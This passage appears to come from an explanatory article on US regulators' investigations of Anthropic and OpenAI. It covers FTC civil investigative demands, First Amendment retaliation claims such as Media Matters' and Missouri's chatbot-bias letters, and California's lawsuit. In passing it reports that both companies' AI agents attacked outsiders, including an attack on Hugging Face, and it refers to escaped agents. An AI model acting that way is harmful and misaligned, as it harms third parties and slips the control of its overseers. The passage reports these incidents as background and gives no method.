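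Ferguson chairs the FTC and also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a body that Trump set up to deal with AI companies. In early October the force told all AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. The order was a response to what Curi called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems (the quotation marks are Curi's). Ferguson had also been openly sceptical of the industry. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety rules while they sought exemptions from competition law. The FTC then sent Anthropic its demands for testimony on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning in the company's S-1.

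But that inference is weak, because OpenAI received the same kind of civil investigative demand on the same day as Anthropic, and people at other companies received demands to testify. The FTC confirmed Anthropic's name and withheld the others. If that was deliberate, it was unfair to Anthropic, but it does not show that the agency treated the company differently in the investigation itself.

The FTC's stated grounds are also ordinary. Both companies had admitted that their agents attacked outsiders, and an agency that polices misleading claims about safety could hardly ignore that. Authorities with no stake in Trump's quarrels asked about the same events. Democrats in the House of Representatives pressed both companies for answers in August, and the European Commission questioned them in October. An FTC under any president would probably have investigated, but it is less certain that it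 would have demanded testimony on the same day.

### Media Matters and the limits on retaliation

Under the Morton Salt test, an American court hardly considers why an agency wants information. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, provides an exception. A recipient can ask a court to block a demand if it can show that

1. it engaged in speech that the Constitution protects,
2. the demand would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and
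3. the agency sent the demand because of the speech.

Media Matters for America, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, used this argument against the FTC. In November 2023 it had reported that X was placing companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers left X, and X sued the group. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a CID as part of an inquiry into whether advertisers and campaign groups had colluded in boycotts. The agency wanted, among other things, documents from the group's litigation with X.

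Media Matters sued in June 2025 instead of waiting for the FTC to take it to court. The FTC argued that the suit was premature because a CID has no force until a judge enforces it. On 15 August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan rejected that argument and issued a preliminary injunction, blocking the demand until the court decides the case. She found that the FTC had probably acted in retaliation, citing hostile remarks about the group by Ferguson and people he had hired, the breadth of the demand, and evidence that Media Matters had cut back its reporting after receiving it. In October 2025, an appeals court refused to suspend the injunction while the FTC appealed.

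The injunction was not a final judgment, but it matters to every recipient of a CID. Under the judge's reasoning, a demand can do harm before anyone enforces it, because receiving one may be enough to make someone stop speaking.

Anthropic would have a harder time with this argument. Its calls for AI regulation are protected speech, and the California ruling would help it show that part of the government resented them. But it would have to prove that the FTC sent the CID because of those calls. The agency could point to the attacks, to its identical treatment of OpenAI, and to requests about incidents and safeguards. Media Matters, by contrast, had mainly published an unwelcome article. By suing for retaliation, Anthropic would also be asking to delay an inquiry that it was describing to investors as a risk, and the delay could worry investors more than the questions do.

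METR is closer to Media Matters in that it is a non-profit whose main product is published research. If officials had attacked its reports before sending it a demand, it might have a good claim. But no such attack seems to have become public, and the FTC has an obvious reason to ask a group that has studied these incidents from the inside.

### Missouri's questions about Donald Trump

Missouri used consumer protection law in a more clearly political way. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, the state's Republican attorney general at the time, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Somebody had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents by their record on antisemitism. Three had put Donald Trump last, and one had declined to answer. Bailey said the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting biased chatbots as neutral. He demanded internal documents about how the companies selected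 or suppressed material to produce such answers.

A company that secretly tuned its chatbot to favour one party while advertising it as impartial might well be deceiving people. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, so a court would have no correct order to compare it with, and three answers to one question are weak evidence of how a company trained its model. The demand also covered political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. Bailey had already lost on First Amendment grounds in 2024, when a federal judge blocked his investigation of Media Matters as probable retaliation.

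Bailey left in September 2025 for a senior post at the FBI, and no lawsuit against the four companies seems to have followed. His letters are still useful for judging the FTC's demands because the agency's proposed policy statement of July 2026 rests on a similar idea, that hidden ideology in a chatbot deceives its users. If the October CIDs include questions about hidden ideology, Anthropic and OpenAI would have a stronger constitutional objection to those questions than to the ones about escaped agents.

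### California goes to court

States can also sue without waiting for the FTC. On 14 October, the day the agency sent its CIDs, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. On 16 November California sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

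California's attorney general can issue subpoenas before filing a case. The state had asked OpenAI in late 2024 about its plan to change its corporate structure, but it is unclear whether the state sent a formal demand about the attack, though it may have done so privately. It had less need for one than regulators usually do, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR had all published accounts of what happened. California sued just under four months after OpenAI's disclosure, shortly after the FTC asked for documents.

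California can also get information through its lawsuit. Once the case moves forward, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, and the judge can order a company that resists to comply. The FTC would first have to go to court to enforce its CID. But California had to make its accusation before seeing OpenAI's internal files, whereas the FTC can read them before deciding whether it has a case. If OpenAI persuades the judge to dismiss the lawsuit early, the state may never see the files.
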